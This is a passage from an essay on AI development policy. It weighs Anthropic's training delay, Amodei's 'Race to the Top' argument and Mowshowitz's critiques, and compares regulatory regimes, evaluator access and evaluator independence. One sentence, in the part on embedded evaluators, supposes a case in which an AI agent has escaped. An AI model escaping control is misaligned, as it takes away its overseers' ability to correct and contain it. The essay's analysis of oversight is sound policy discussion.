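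A company that waits alone loses ground to its rivals, which could explain why Anthropic has adopted a trial wait of only 14 days while Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90. As part of the same effort, Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. That looks like a sacrifice, though Parekh (2026), in *AI*, notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the news. One morning's trading is weak evidence of what the delay will cost the company. Treating the race as a dilemma for companies also leaves out the public, who bear much of the risk and don't get to choose whether to race.

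Developers usually justify continuing to build by saying that others would build the technology anyway. On its own this is a weak defence, as it was for the camp economist whose colleagues were willing to replace him. In Part 2, Amodei makes the stronger claim that Anthropic could reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world in which it didn't exist. He calls the method a "Race to the Top", in which Anthropic adopts a good safety practice and its rivals copy it to compete for staff and customers.

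When someone takes a job at Anthropic because of a particular practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few people have done so, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz likes this but worries that some candidates praise the practice only to seem a good fit for Anthropic. He also argues that a leading company that races towards superintelligence pushes others to do the same. Amodei concedes that being ahead accelerates the field, and that the Race to the Top still works to some extent for a company that isn't in the lead.

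Both effects could be real, so the net result depends on their sizes. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe would be 10 per cent without the company. Suppose also that the chance falls by 2 percentage points because rivals copy its safety practices, but rises by 3 because its competition leaves everyone less time for safety work. The company would then raise the risk to 11 per cent, even if every good practice it describes is genuine. Nobody has measured either effect for Anthropic, and its stories about recruitment are relevant to only one of them.

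Mowshowitz also asks Amodei whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant countries and companies. This is a good test because nobody else would be building during such a pause. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", and two of his three reasons, the benefits of AI and his belief that people can build it safely, don't depend on what rivals do. If he would reject even a universal pause, his case for building rests on how he weighs those benefits against the risks. Some of his critics weigh them differently. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes Representative Greg Casar, who wants to ban AI that is too powerful for people to control.

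Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible. Lehane similarly says OpenAI will slow or stop if continuing would pose an "unacceptable" risk. Each company would decide for itself whether its condition had been met. The promises would be worth more if the companies said beforehand what evidence would make them stop and let someone else decide whether that evidence had appeared.

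### What would let outsiders test the claim

A developer that recommends a regime should disclose its own ends, as any campaigner should, and how it weighs them. Amodei hopes for cures but also wants a delay, which could postpone them. Suppose, for illustration, that AI-designed medicines would save 5 million lives a year and a delay would postpone them by 75 days. About a million people would die as a result. Counting only the 8 billion people now alive, the delay would still save more lives than it lost, in expectation, if it cut the chance of everyone dying by more than about 1 in 8,000. If a developer published its own estimates, a patient and a security official could each see exactly where they disagreed with it.

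The developer should also name the regimes it rejected. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper on how developers might halt work on dangerous models, sets out four options. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, or all submit to a single auditor. Alternatively, the law could require them to run tests and pause. A developer that favours the legal requirement should explain why the other three options would do worse.

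Rival developers don't all recommend the same regime, so a legislature could ask them to forecast the effects of each other's proposals. In a June 2026 blueprint, which Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*, OpenAI wanted a government centre to test the most capable models and recommend safeguards, but not to approve or block their release. Amodei's November outline would let regulators block both training and release. Dave Karpf, who writes about technology companies, objected in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that monitors achieve little without serious government penalties behind them. His objection is a reason to look closely at OpenAI's proposal, which gives the centre no power to block releases.

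Sharing data is more difficult, since some of it is commercially valuable and some could help an attacker. Embedded evaluators are meant to avoid this problem by examining the evidence inside the company. Mowshowitz reports that the companies have let evaluators in but, partly to protect their intellectual property, haven't given them the full access they promised. Even with full access, an evaluator could confirm that an agent had escaped but couldn't learn from the company's files whether a waiting period would prevent more accidents than liability would. To judge that, other analysts need the company's forecasts and the assumptions behind them.

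Independent analysts may then disagree with the company about means. The New Indian Express describes a model of an AI race built by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks. In one scenario, the leader pauses while a rival sprints to catch up. The model implies that the rival stops sprinting when its fear of a catastrophe grows, not when it runs short of chips. Amodei emphasises restricting China's chips much more than sharing evidence of danger with Beijing. The model could be wrong, but anyone can examine its assumptions, including people who want China to have the chips.

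The analysts also need some independence from the developer. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* complains that METR, the evaluator Amodei named in September, gets part of its money from a funder whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. It also reports that Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture $1 billion over five years to be an evaluator. Neither fact would show that an evaluation was wrong, but a legislator who can't repeat the work would again have to decide how far to trust someone with an interest in the answer. She could instead have the legislature pay for the study and let the startups and the libertarian programmer propose regimes for the analysts to compare.
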